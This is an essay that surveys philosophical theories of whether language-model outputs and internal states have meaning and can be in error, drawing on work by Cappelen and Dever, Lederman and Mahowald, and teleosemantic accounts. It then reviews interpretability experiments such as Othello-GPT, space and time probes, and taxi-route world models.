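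Cappelen and Dever find some suggestive evidence of alien content in a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe what activated the artificial neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron seemed to respond to expressions of certainty. For another, the best description was "truth, skin, or sun". Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of a neuron's behaviour. Cappelen and Dever caution that this doesn't establish alien content, because a neuron may respond to several ordinary things at once, or GPT-4 may have described it poorly.

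It is harder to show that an AI system is wrong if its words may express categories unlike ours. Suppose Lucie repays every loan on time. "Lucie is high risk" may then be false in English, but if the system expressed some other category, it may have been right about her and its readers may have mistranslated it. Without limits, this defense could excuse any error. One could also suppose that "2002" meant 2001 when GPT-4o gave the date of Kalai's dissertation. The defense therefore needs evidence that the system sorts things differently from us. In ordinary cases, Cappelen and Dever can reject it, because they think it is obvious that "Paris is the capital of France" is about Paris.

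People might also learn an alien category by adopting a word for it. Cappelen and Dever invent the word "gloobish" for the feature that a system picks out when its red light flashes. Whether the system could be wrong would depend on how people used the word. If they applied "gloobish" to anything that made the light flash, the system could never misapply it. But a faulty sensor could make the light flash at something that wasn't gloobish if the word stood for a property that the light normally detects.

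### Borrowed meaning

One can also accept that models have no intentions and still hold that their outputs have meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, that pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

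Suppose the wind blows a page from a biography of Shakespeare into a broken photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald say that it refers derivatively, because it is causally connected to a word that somebody wrote. But a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before, which makes this explanation harder to apply. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem by considering much simpler programs.

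One program draws single words at random from its source text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, like a sentence formed by wind in sand. Another program takes a whole sentence and replaces the name in it with another. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

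Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves the intelligibility of its training text. Preserving grammar alone would not be enough, since some grammatical strings are nonsense. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, whereas they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit from the training text both the meanings of its words and whatever binds them into a sentence.

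Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page in that language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. It is harder to answer their other point, that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying doesn't alter the text too much. Someone who copied out a book carelessly enough, they say, would lose what its author meant. A language model rearranges its sources far more than a photocopier does, and Lederman and Mahowald have no exact rule for how much a text can be rearranged before it loses its meaning. They judge, for example, that if a program chooses each word only from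 the one before it, its longer sentences are probably not meaningful.

### A name for a new thing

If a model's words borrow their meaning from human use, it is hard to explain how a name the model invents can refer to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the task succeeds only if nobody in the training text had used it for him.

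They think a second kind of case is even harder, in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names the parts. Suppose it draws a house between two trees, calls the left tree "Orla" and the right tree "Brock", and adds that Brock is taller than Orla. Nobody could have named these trees earlier, because they didn't exist. Yet anyone can check whether Brock is taller by counting the lines of characters. If "Brock" refers to the tree and the model has no intentions, the reference has to come from some person.

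Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people it might come from:

- Raters may have shaped the model through RLHF, but models without that training would probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- Designers may have intended the model's words to have their usual meanings. But one team could build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another built the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's "Brock" referred to a tree.
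- The user may have intended the new names to refer to parts of the picture. But a program that sent random prompts to the model could hit on this request by chance, and the names would seem to refer just as well.
- Readers may give the names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but a simple version would also give meaning to writing by the wind. A version that requires readers to be able to learn something from the words would exclude the wind, but it would include a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and who croaked only before it rained.

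A bibliotechnist could reply that these groups don't all have to fail together. In an ordinary conversation, the user who asked for names could supply the reference, and in the random case the bibliotechnist could deny that "Brock" refers to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a broader version of this denial, that most model text is meaningful but newly coined names aren't. But if "Brock" doesn't refer to anything, a sentence that anyone can check against the picture has no truth value.

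They prefer to explore the possibility that models have intentions after all. On a theory called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must make accurate, easily derived predictions across a wide range of situations. An apple's supposed desire to fall fails this test, because gravity predicts much more. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fails it too, even if it could convince someone for an hour, because a description of its program would also predict its mistakes. Modern models have no comparably simple description. If interpretationism is true, a model can therefore intend "Brock" to refer to the tree. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would want to find a concept inside the model that explains its use of the name, whereas an interpretationist doesn't require any particular inner state.

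### What the designers meant

Designers' intentions deserve more attention than Lederman and Mahowald give them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the online journal nonsite.org, concludes that ChatGPT's sentences have truth values because its designers made it to give true answers to questions. Its first example is an email account shared by a father and son, both called Samuel, who each receive automatic messages from their bank. Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers, together with what each customer wrote on a form, are enough to determine which man it refers to. Similarly, a thermostat that shows the right temperature displays a truth because its designers built it to do so.

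The essay rejects Koch's claim that training passes reference on to a model. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where it doesn't matter what the philosophers meant. But such a count yields a number, while a model outputs words from the texts. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's description of how it works, while acknowledging that ChatGPT can't introspect. This is weak support, because in another exchange printed with the essay, ChatGPT came rather close to Koch's view by describing its training as preserving the causal continuity that secures reference for people.

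Cappelen and Dever doubt that designers' intentions could extend to a model's words. Programmers write the training code, but the weights result from a process that they can't predict or fully understand, using more text than anyone could read. This doesn't seem decisive, because an engineer can try out circuits until one keeps time, without understanding why it works, and then put it in a clock so that people can tell the time. A developer that tests a model and releases it to answer questions has a purpose for it in much the same sense.

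Human text still has to play some part. The essay accepts that a perfect duplicate of a language model that arose by accident wouldn't state truths. The duplicate would have neither designers nor human sources, so it can't show which of them matters. Baggio and Murphy's model, which learned English from accidental ant trails, is a better test because it had designers but no human sources. If its words meant nothing, design alone would not be enough to give words meaning.

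### Whose error is it?

When a model writes "Warsaw lies on the Oder", Hattiangadi and Schoubye would attribute any error to the reader. They think the reader gives the words a meaning, which they call ersatz meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced them. A reader who believes the sentence makes an objective error about Warsaw, but if nobody believes it, there is no error. They also advise readers to choose the interpretation they can expect to learn most from. So if a model printed Sita's sentence about the bat, a reader who could see the sports equipment in the window should take the words in the sense that makes them true. On this account, a model couldn't make the mistake Sita made with that sentence.

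Under bibliotechnism, we can often trace a model's mistake to the people who wrote the text. If an atlas puts Warsaw on the Oder and a model repeats the claim, the atlas's author made the mistake and the model passed it on. But a model may produce "Plato was born in 1564" from an accurate sentence about Shakespeare. Whoever wrote that sentence made no mistake, and possibly no one has ever believed the model's version. The model's sentence is false without expressing anyone's false belief. GPT-4o's answer about Kalai looks more like this than like a copied mistake.

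On the design view, the false sentence is a malfunction, like a thermostat that shows 70 degrees in a room at 60. The designers haven't said anything false about Warsaw, though they may have made mistakes in building or testing the system. But a false reading isn't always a malfunction. A landlord could have a thermostat built to read two degrees too high so that his tenants would turn the heating down. Its readings would be false even though it worked as he intended. Designers' intentions may help determine what a display is about, but whether it is right depends on the actual temperature of the room.

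The error can be the model's own only if models have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model then outputs the unsupported claim that Lu teaches at Harvard. If we suppose it believes this, we can predict it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the prediction holds, an interpretationist has reason to say that the model is wrong about Lu. If the model gave radically inconsistent answers to further questions about Lu, the supposed belief would no longer explain anything, and the model would have produced several false sentences with no mistaken belief behind them. One wrong dissertation title isn't enough to tell which of these cases describes GPT-4o.

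A mistake about the invented tree is the hardest kind to attribute to anyone but the model. Suppose the model writes that Brock is taller than Orla when Brock is the shorter tree. No earlier author was wrong about Brock, and the designers had never heard of it. The user may have asked for the names, but she didn't make the comparison, and a reader who counts the lines won't believe it. Anyone who thinks a mistake has occurred must either attribute it to the model or accept that nobody made it.

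## Can training fix what a model's internal states stand for?

If a model itself made a mistake about the invented tree, something in the model presumably represented Brock as taller than it was. An interpretationist would judge whether it did from the model's behaviour. Another approach, which philosophers developed mainly to explain animal minds, looks at the history of the state behind the behaviour. On this approach, a state can be wrong if evolution, learning or training gave it a function that it fails to perform.

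### The frog and the pellet

If a frog's neural state were about whatever causes it, a frog that snapped at a bee or a small, dark, moving pellet would make no mistake, because the state would be about flies-or-bees-or-pellets. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another "or" to what the state is about.

Finding a state's most frequent cause isn't enough to determine what the state represents. If it were, a frog in a laboratory with more pellets than flies would represent pellets, and would be wrong whenever it caught a fly. A state can also correlate poorly with its object while working as it should. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a predator detector should give many false alarms if a single missed predator could be fatal. Such a detector presumably represents predators even if wind in the grass sets it off most of the time.

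Teleosemantics appeals to functions instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. A stopped heart still has this function, so we can say that something has gone wrong. Similarly, the frog's ancestors did well because the neural state made them snap at flies. If this gave the state the function of occurring when a fly is present, the pellet makes it occur when it shouldn't.

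The philosophers Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed this idea in different ways, and they don't all agree on whether the frog misrepresents the pellet. Millikan thinks that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the frog uses it. The state is useful only if the thing in front of the frog is food, so it represents frog food, and the pellet causes an error. For Neander, the content depends instead on the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, and a pellet is one of those, so the frog has represented it correctly even though it doesn't get a meal. Dretske added that learning can give a state a function within one animal's lifetime, by putting the state in control of a movement because of what it indicates. His version is the easiest to extend to machines that learn.

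The same choice arises for a language model. A model might have a feature, meaning a pattern of activity in the network, that is usually active when a text is about Warsaw and makes the model more likely to mention the city's Palace of Culture. If a user then asks for a hotel in the Polish city with Wawel Castle, which is Kraków, the feature might become active anyway and the model might recommend a hotel beside the Palace of Culture. If a feature stands for whatever it correlates with, this one stands for both Warsaw and Kraków when Kraków is described by its castle, and it can't be wrong. If training kept the feature because it helped the model deal with Warsaw, it has misfired. But someone who reasoned as Neander does about the frog could say that training kept the feature for responding to certain combinations of words. If the user's question contained such a combination, the feature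 did what it was supposed to do.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière released "The Vector Grounding Problem" in April 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. The title refers to Harnad's symbol grounding problem as it arises for a model's vectors. The abstract of an earlier draft argued that certain models, particularly those trained with RLHF, could overcome this problem. The published abstract no longer singles out RLHF, and argues that language models can meet two conditions drawn from teleosemantics.

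Before arguing for this, they distinguish five things that researchers have meant by grounding. Applied to the name "Warsaw", they are as follows:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the city itself.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations from perception or movement, such as a memory of the skyline.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "Poland" and "capital".
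- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they adjust to each other until they use the name for the same place.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with stored information, such as an entry in a database.

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. A memory of the skyline and a database entry are both further representations, and we can ask what makes either of them about Warsaw. They think Harnad's own proposal postpones his question rather than answering it, because it relied on the senses. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

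The argument that language models have referential grounding then goes roughly like this:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
2. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so states that a model forms by learning from the text can carry information about the world.
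3. Training is a kind of selection, because it strengthens or weakens internal states according to the outputs they help to produce.
4. At least some training favours states because the information they carry about the world helps the model produce accurate outputs.
5. So some of a model's states represent things in the world, and can misrepresent them.

In support of the second premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they have learned about it from others. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle here, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Someone who reads about uranium has also handled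 metal and felt heat, the kind of experience Harnad thought a learner must draw on. In their blog post about the final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people's reports. But they think this affects how a model's states came to be about uranium, not whether they are about it.

### Selection for accuracy

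The fourth premise is the most controversial. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, concerns only language. But a thing can perform a further function through its immediate one, as a heart circulates blood by contracting. They argue that post-training can give a model's states such a further function.

A 2025 draft describes a simplified case in which training gives a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Judges compare pairs of responses and prefer whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred responses more likely. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive or grow stronger because of how they relate to the world, and so acquire the function of tracking it. They can have this function even if the model isn't very accurate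 and still hallucinates, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as post-training made the difference between states that are about something and states that aren't, since base models already have most of the abilities that impress people. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a state is about is a separate matter from how impressive the system is. Plenty of simple animals have states that are about something. This seems right, but if post-training is marginal, it may also reach few of a model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which post-training emphasised accuracy. Probably no rater ever judged an answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation, so it isn't obvious that the states behind GPT-4o's answer had a function to do with him.

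Millikan's work suggests a reply. A honeybee's dance can direct other bees to a meadow that no bee has danced about before, because selection favoured a general way of matching dances to places. Post-training might similarly favour a general way of recalling facts about named people, and a new state could then get its content from that mechanism. This reply depends on how models work. If a model recalled well-documented facts by one process and made up plausible titles by another, selection for accuracy would have favoured the process GPT-4o didn't use.

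Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone can sometimes fix what a model's internal states stand for. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so prediction may favour states that track the situation over memorising each sentence separately. For example, a network that kept track of which city was Poland's capital could use this to predict sentences about embassies, parliaments and state visits. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this most plausible in limited domains with strict rules, and cite a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and came to encode the state of the board.

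Because the theory relies so heavily on history, cameras and robot bodies do little by themselves. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, succeeds whenever it pairs an image with the caption that came with it. If someone had labelled a photograph of Kraków "Warsaw", matching the two would still count as a success. SayCan is a robot that uses a language model to break instructions into steps, but its developers didn't adjust the language model according to whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore doubt that the body gives the language model any new content. They are more hopeful about systems such as RT-2, whose developers took a model trained on images and text and trained it further to control a robot. An internal state that helps a gripper close around a cup can then persist because of where the cup really was.

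The theory also implies that two models with identical weights can differ in what their states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. The two would give the same answers, but they say the random model's states would represent nothing, at least until someone trained it, because nothing in its past determines which of its outputs count as successes. In another case, a model that has had only pretraining happens to have the same weights as one that has also had post-training. Its states would have whatever content prediction can supply, but not the content that comes from selection for accuracy. If both models called Warsaw the capital of Australia, perhaps only the post-trained one would have misrepresented Australia. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject theories that rely on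 history, though the theory's defenders accept the same result for a person assembled by chance in a lightning strike.

### When the capital moves

Williams approaches the problem through structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. In the rat's hippocampus, certain cells are active when the rat is in certain places, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections. The network of cells therefore mirrors the layout of the places, and rats may use it to find the shortest route to a goal, according to some models of navigation.

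Such correspondences are too common to be enough for representation. Distances between points in the activation space of a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how closely those relations match the outside ones. Language models seem able to meet the first requirement. Merullo and colleagues found, for example, that adding a single vector at certain layers often pushed a model from a country's name towards the name of its capital.

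The second requirement is harder, because we first have to know what counts as success. Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

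Williams uses a model's training history to choose between these tasks. On his account, a model that has only been pretrained has the overall task of producing probable text, because pretraining doesn't penalise a likely continuation for being false. RLHF can give a model a different task, because raters reject some answers for being false and their rejections change the model.

A model's overall task of predicting text doesn't determine what every state inside it represents. Williams imagines a model that represents the real relations between countries and capitals, then adjusts its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. This model would output a false sentence without ever misrepresenting the capital. Another model might predict the same sentence directly from how often the words occur together.

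Williams proposes an experiment to tell the two apart, using countries that writers often pair with a famous city that isn't the capital, such as Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. Researchers would alter a layer of the model to match either the true capitals or the usual pairings more closely, and see which change improved performance more. For a base model, performance would have to mean predicting probable text. He notes that one study of how models encode locations scored base models on true answers instead, which he considers the wrong measure.

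Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* gives a detailed account of states that concern only text. An embedding is a vector that an algorithm assigns to a word. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk with the same title, the project starts from Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that was among the first widely used methods of making embeddings. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. He also classes them among what Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. A bee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

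On Mallory's account, the embedding for "Warsaw" could be wrong about which words "Warsaw" appears with. If the Polish government moved to Kraków, the embedding wouldn't become wrong as long as people kept using the word in the same contexts. This is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because the later vectors that a large language model computes from its embeddings might have acquired a function that the embeddings lack.

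### Truth or approval?

Williams's treatment of RLHF leaves out the possibility that the raters in his example have not heard about the move either. They would then prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków", and training on their preferences would strengthen a false answer. The model is changed directly by the rater's approval or, in most RLHF, by a second network's prediction of that approval. The truth can affect the model only by affecting the rater. So perhaps the model's states have the function of tracking what raters will accept.

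Approval plays the role in training that food plays for a frog, because a model is rewarded for a falsehood if a rater approves it. A defender of Williams could instead compare approval to the little black flying things that frogs snap at. Williams argues that the snapping persisted because those things were usually flies, or nutritious, and approval might similarly have been a sign of truth, which was what mattered. But a pellet that looks like a fly never fed a frog, so it differs from a falsehood that wins approval.

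Training a model is more like training a sniffer dog. If the handler opens each suitcase and gives the dog a biscuit only when there are drugs inside, it seems natural to say that the dog's response has the function of detecting drugs, even if the dog sometimes mistakes flour for cocaine. If the handler never opens the suitcases and rewards the dog for picking passengers the handler already suspects, the dog is learning to detect the handler's suspicions. RLHF probably includes both kinds of case. A rater who looks up the capital of Poland lets the fact influence the model, but a rater who prefers the more confident of two answers about an obscure dissertation doesn't. The function of a model's states may therefore vary with the subject, and in some areas the training history may give us no more reason to think that they track truth than that they track approval.

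Coelho Mollo and Millière are not very worried about this kind of indeterminacy. They treat theories of content as scientific theories, to be judged by what they explain, and think the traditional demand for perfectly determinate content is misguided. That may be fine for a psychologist explaining why frogs catch flies, since "fly" and "frog food" usually explain the behavior equally well. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model was wrong about Poland, because the model would be wrong under one candidate content and right under another.

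Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, suggests a useful way to compare them. He says that every representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that wouldn't. Consider the state that leads a model to answer "Warsaw" after the unreported move. The possible functions divide the possibilities differently:

| What training selected the state for | What the state represents | Is the state wrong after the move? |
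|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | That Warsaw is Poland's capital | Yes |
| Matching what people write | That people usually give "Warsaw" as the answer | No, until people start to write "Kraków" |
| Winning raters' approval | That raters will accept "Warsaw" | Only if the raters have heard the news |

The philosopher Quentin Ruyant's view that models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions seems closest to the second row. In 2026, he combined it with the proposal that a model's outputs work as props in a game of make-believe. When children pretend that tree stumps are bears, the stumps are props, and a stump behind the shed means there is a bear behind the shed in the game. Similarly, a chatbot's answer would lead its readers to imagine that somebody had told them the capital of Poland. If the answer is wrong, someone in the game has made a false claim, but the model's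 states may still have correctly represented that answer as a suitable thing to write.

The verdict depends on what "appropriate" means. If an answer to a factual question is appropriate only when it is true, then a state that represents "Warsaw" as appropriate is wrong after the move, and Ruyant's view gives the same result as the first row. His contrast between representing the world and representing language holds only if a false answer can be appropriate. That is possible in pretraining but may not be in post-training, at least where raters check the facts.

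Another philosopher, Vladimír Havlík, bases the meaning of a model's words on the corpus, the text the model learned from. This could mean only that the corpus explains how the words got their meaning, in which case "Warsaw" could still refer to a city and the answer could still be false. But if the corpus also determined which answers were correct, the verdict would differ from the one in every row of the table. People would eventually hear the news and write "Kraków", and the raters would hear it too, but the old corpus would not change. The model's answer would therefore remain correct by that standard long after everyone in Poland knew it was false.

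## What have researchers found by looking inside models?

A model can be wrong about Poland's capital in the way Coelho Mollo and Millière describe only if some state inside it carries information about the capital and helps to produce its answers. Whether a model has such states is partly an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by recording and altering any number the network computes. Their clearest results come from small networks trained on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits. The evidence about large language models is more mixed.

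### Reading a state and changing it

As a model processes a text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a much smaller model that researchers train to predict some variable from these activations. To test whether a model encodes where cities are, for example, they could feed it the names of a thousand cities, train a probe on the activations and true latitudes for 800 of them, and see how well it predicts the latitudes of the other 200. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe can do more computation of its own, so when it succeeds, it is less clear whether the model had already computed the variable or the probe did.

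A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but the model may never use that information. Similarly, a geologist might tell where a walker has been from the mud on her boots, even though the walker doesn't use the mud to find her way.

To test whether a model uses the information its activations encode, researchers change the activations while the model is running so that they encode a different value, then check whether the output changes to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge was mentioned in English or another language or shown in a picture. When they held the feature at ten times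 its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses this feature. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, but setting it to ten times its maximum takes the model far outside the range in which it normally works. A more convincing test would be to make a modest change and predict exactly what the model should do next, which is easiest in a game with known rules.

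### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. Each move was listed only as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square on which players can move. The lists contained nothing about colours, flipping or the shape of the board.

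After Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on square C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than linear probes did on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe was not computing the board state by itself.

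For the intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from a white disc to a black one. If the network used this information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, its predictions contained 2.68 errors on average before the intervention and 0.12 after it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered boards. Average errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06, although the network could not have been trained on moves from such a board.

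These results support the view that the network's internal state matches the board and that the network uses this state to make predictions. The researchers introduced an error themselves by changing the state so that it no longer matched the game in the transcript. The network's predictions then went wrong in just the way one would expect of a player who had misremembered one disc.

Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they tested whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network and found that a linear probe works well if it reads whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained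 seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and report that they all learned the layout of the board and encoded it in similar ways.

Othello is a very favourable case, however, because the list of moves completely determines the board, the rules never change, and researchers can calculate the correct state of every square. If two people were playing on a wooden board and one accidentally flipped a disc with her sleeve, the network would still encode the board that follows from the moves. Its training would not determine whether it was wrong about the wooden board or right about the recorded game. Most text about the world is less complete than an Othello transcript, and some of it is false.

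### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed names and headlines to ordinary language models from the Llama-2 family and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each one. The probes predicted the locations of places across the world, within the United States and within New York City, and the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. Such probes are usually scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Many of the scores were high, and nonlinear probes scored only slightly better.

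But a name can give away its location. Anyone who knows a little about European spelling could guess that a town whose name ends in "-ów" is in Poland, without having any idea where the town is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the published scores with what a probe could achieve from spelling alone. If spelling gives a score of f and the probe on the model's activations gives p, the probe has recovered a share of what was left to explain:

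(p − f) / (1 − f)

For instance, if f were 0.5 and p were 0.85, the probe would have recovered 70% of the remainder. In the actual data, spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score for places in the world and the United States. The probes still recover between 63% and 77% of what remains, so the activations contain much information about location that the names don't.

The map of New York City is much weaker. The smaller Llama-2 model scores only 0.219 there, and *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the New York scores could come from either a map of the city or clues in the names. Gurnee and Tegmark's own check supports this, since probes did only slightly better than chance on a borough they hadn't been trained on.

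Even the good scores for the world may have another explanation. Williams warns that a model's states may match one structure only because they match another that resembles it. Writers tend to mention Warsaw with Łódź more often than with Lima, so a record of which places people mention together would resemble a map. To show that a model had represented locations, we would want to see it use those states for a task that depends on where places are, such as estimating a distance it had never read. We would also want to test cases where geography and the pattern of mentions differ. The probe scores alone are evidence that the model's states match the world, but not that the model uses those states or can be wrong about the world.

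### Good directions from a bad map?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn Manhattan's street map from directions alone. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and wrote each route as its origin and destination followed by a list of turns. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on variations of these that allowed for traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

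All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. Linear probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations between 91% and 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues show that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a program represents the board. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each a thousand squares high, in which the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random encodes nothing about the position, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

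They therefore tested longer stretches of a route. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A network with the right map would accept the same continuations in both cases and score 1. The random-walk network scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that the random-walk network's routes would require, it included streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether a good map with occasional slips could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They also tested detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. When 10% of turns were replaced, the shortest-route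 network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%, while the random-walk network was unaffected. Even with three-quarters of its turns replaced, the random-walk network produced valid routes 74% of the time.

All this evidence came from the routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a very accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, their method identified the taxi's position correctly at least nine times in ten.

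Beckmann and colleagues also showed that the network uses this information. When a taxi was one turn away from its destination, they changed the activations to encode a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. The network chose the turn that would be right from the encoded intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never when they left the activations unchanged. A separate part of the activations encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed this part, the network still chose legal turns, but the taxi seldom reached a distant destination.

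The routes suggested such a strange map partly because the network sometimes confuses one intersection with another. It has to encode more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. When a taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the signal for its true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not where the taxi is. These errors accounted for about a quarter of the illegal turns in the main test. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the mistaken signal in these cases, the probability of an illegal turn fell by more than half. Continuously strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

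This is better evidence of misrepresentation than the intervention in Othello-GPT, because nobody introduced the error deliberately. The network had a state that normally tracks the taxi's position, but the state indicated the wrong intersection, which led to the illegal turn. The case is still artificial, because there was no taxi and the list of turns determined its supposed position. If New York reversed a one-way street, the network would still give the old direction. Whether its state was then wrong about Manhattan would depend on the theories of function that Williams and others discuss.

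Beckmann and colleagues' reply is also limited to networks trained on random walks. In the other two networks, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections passed the nine-in-ten test, and the networks almost never completed a route with adversarial detours. These results seem hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' average probe scores of 91% and 92% for the same two networks. The difference may arise partly because an average over trips gives more weight to intersections that routes often cross, though the two teams also used different methods and layers. The original conclusion, that the networks gave good directions on ordinary trips without a good map, seems largely right for these two.

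### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets using ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

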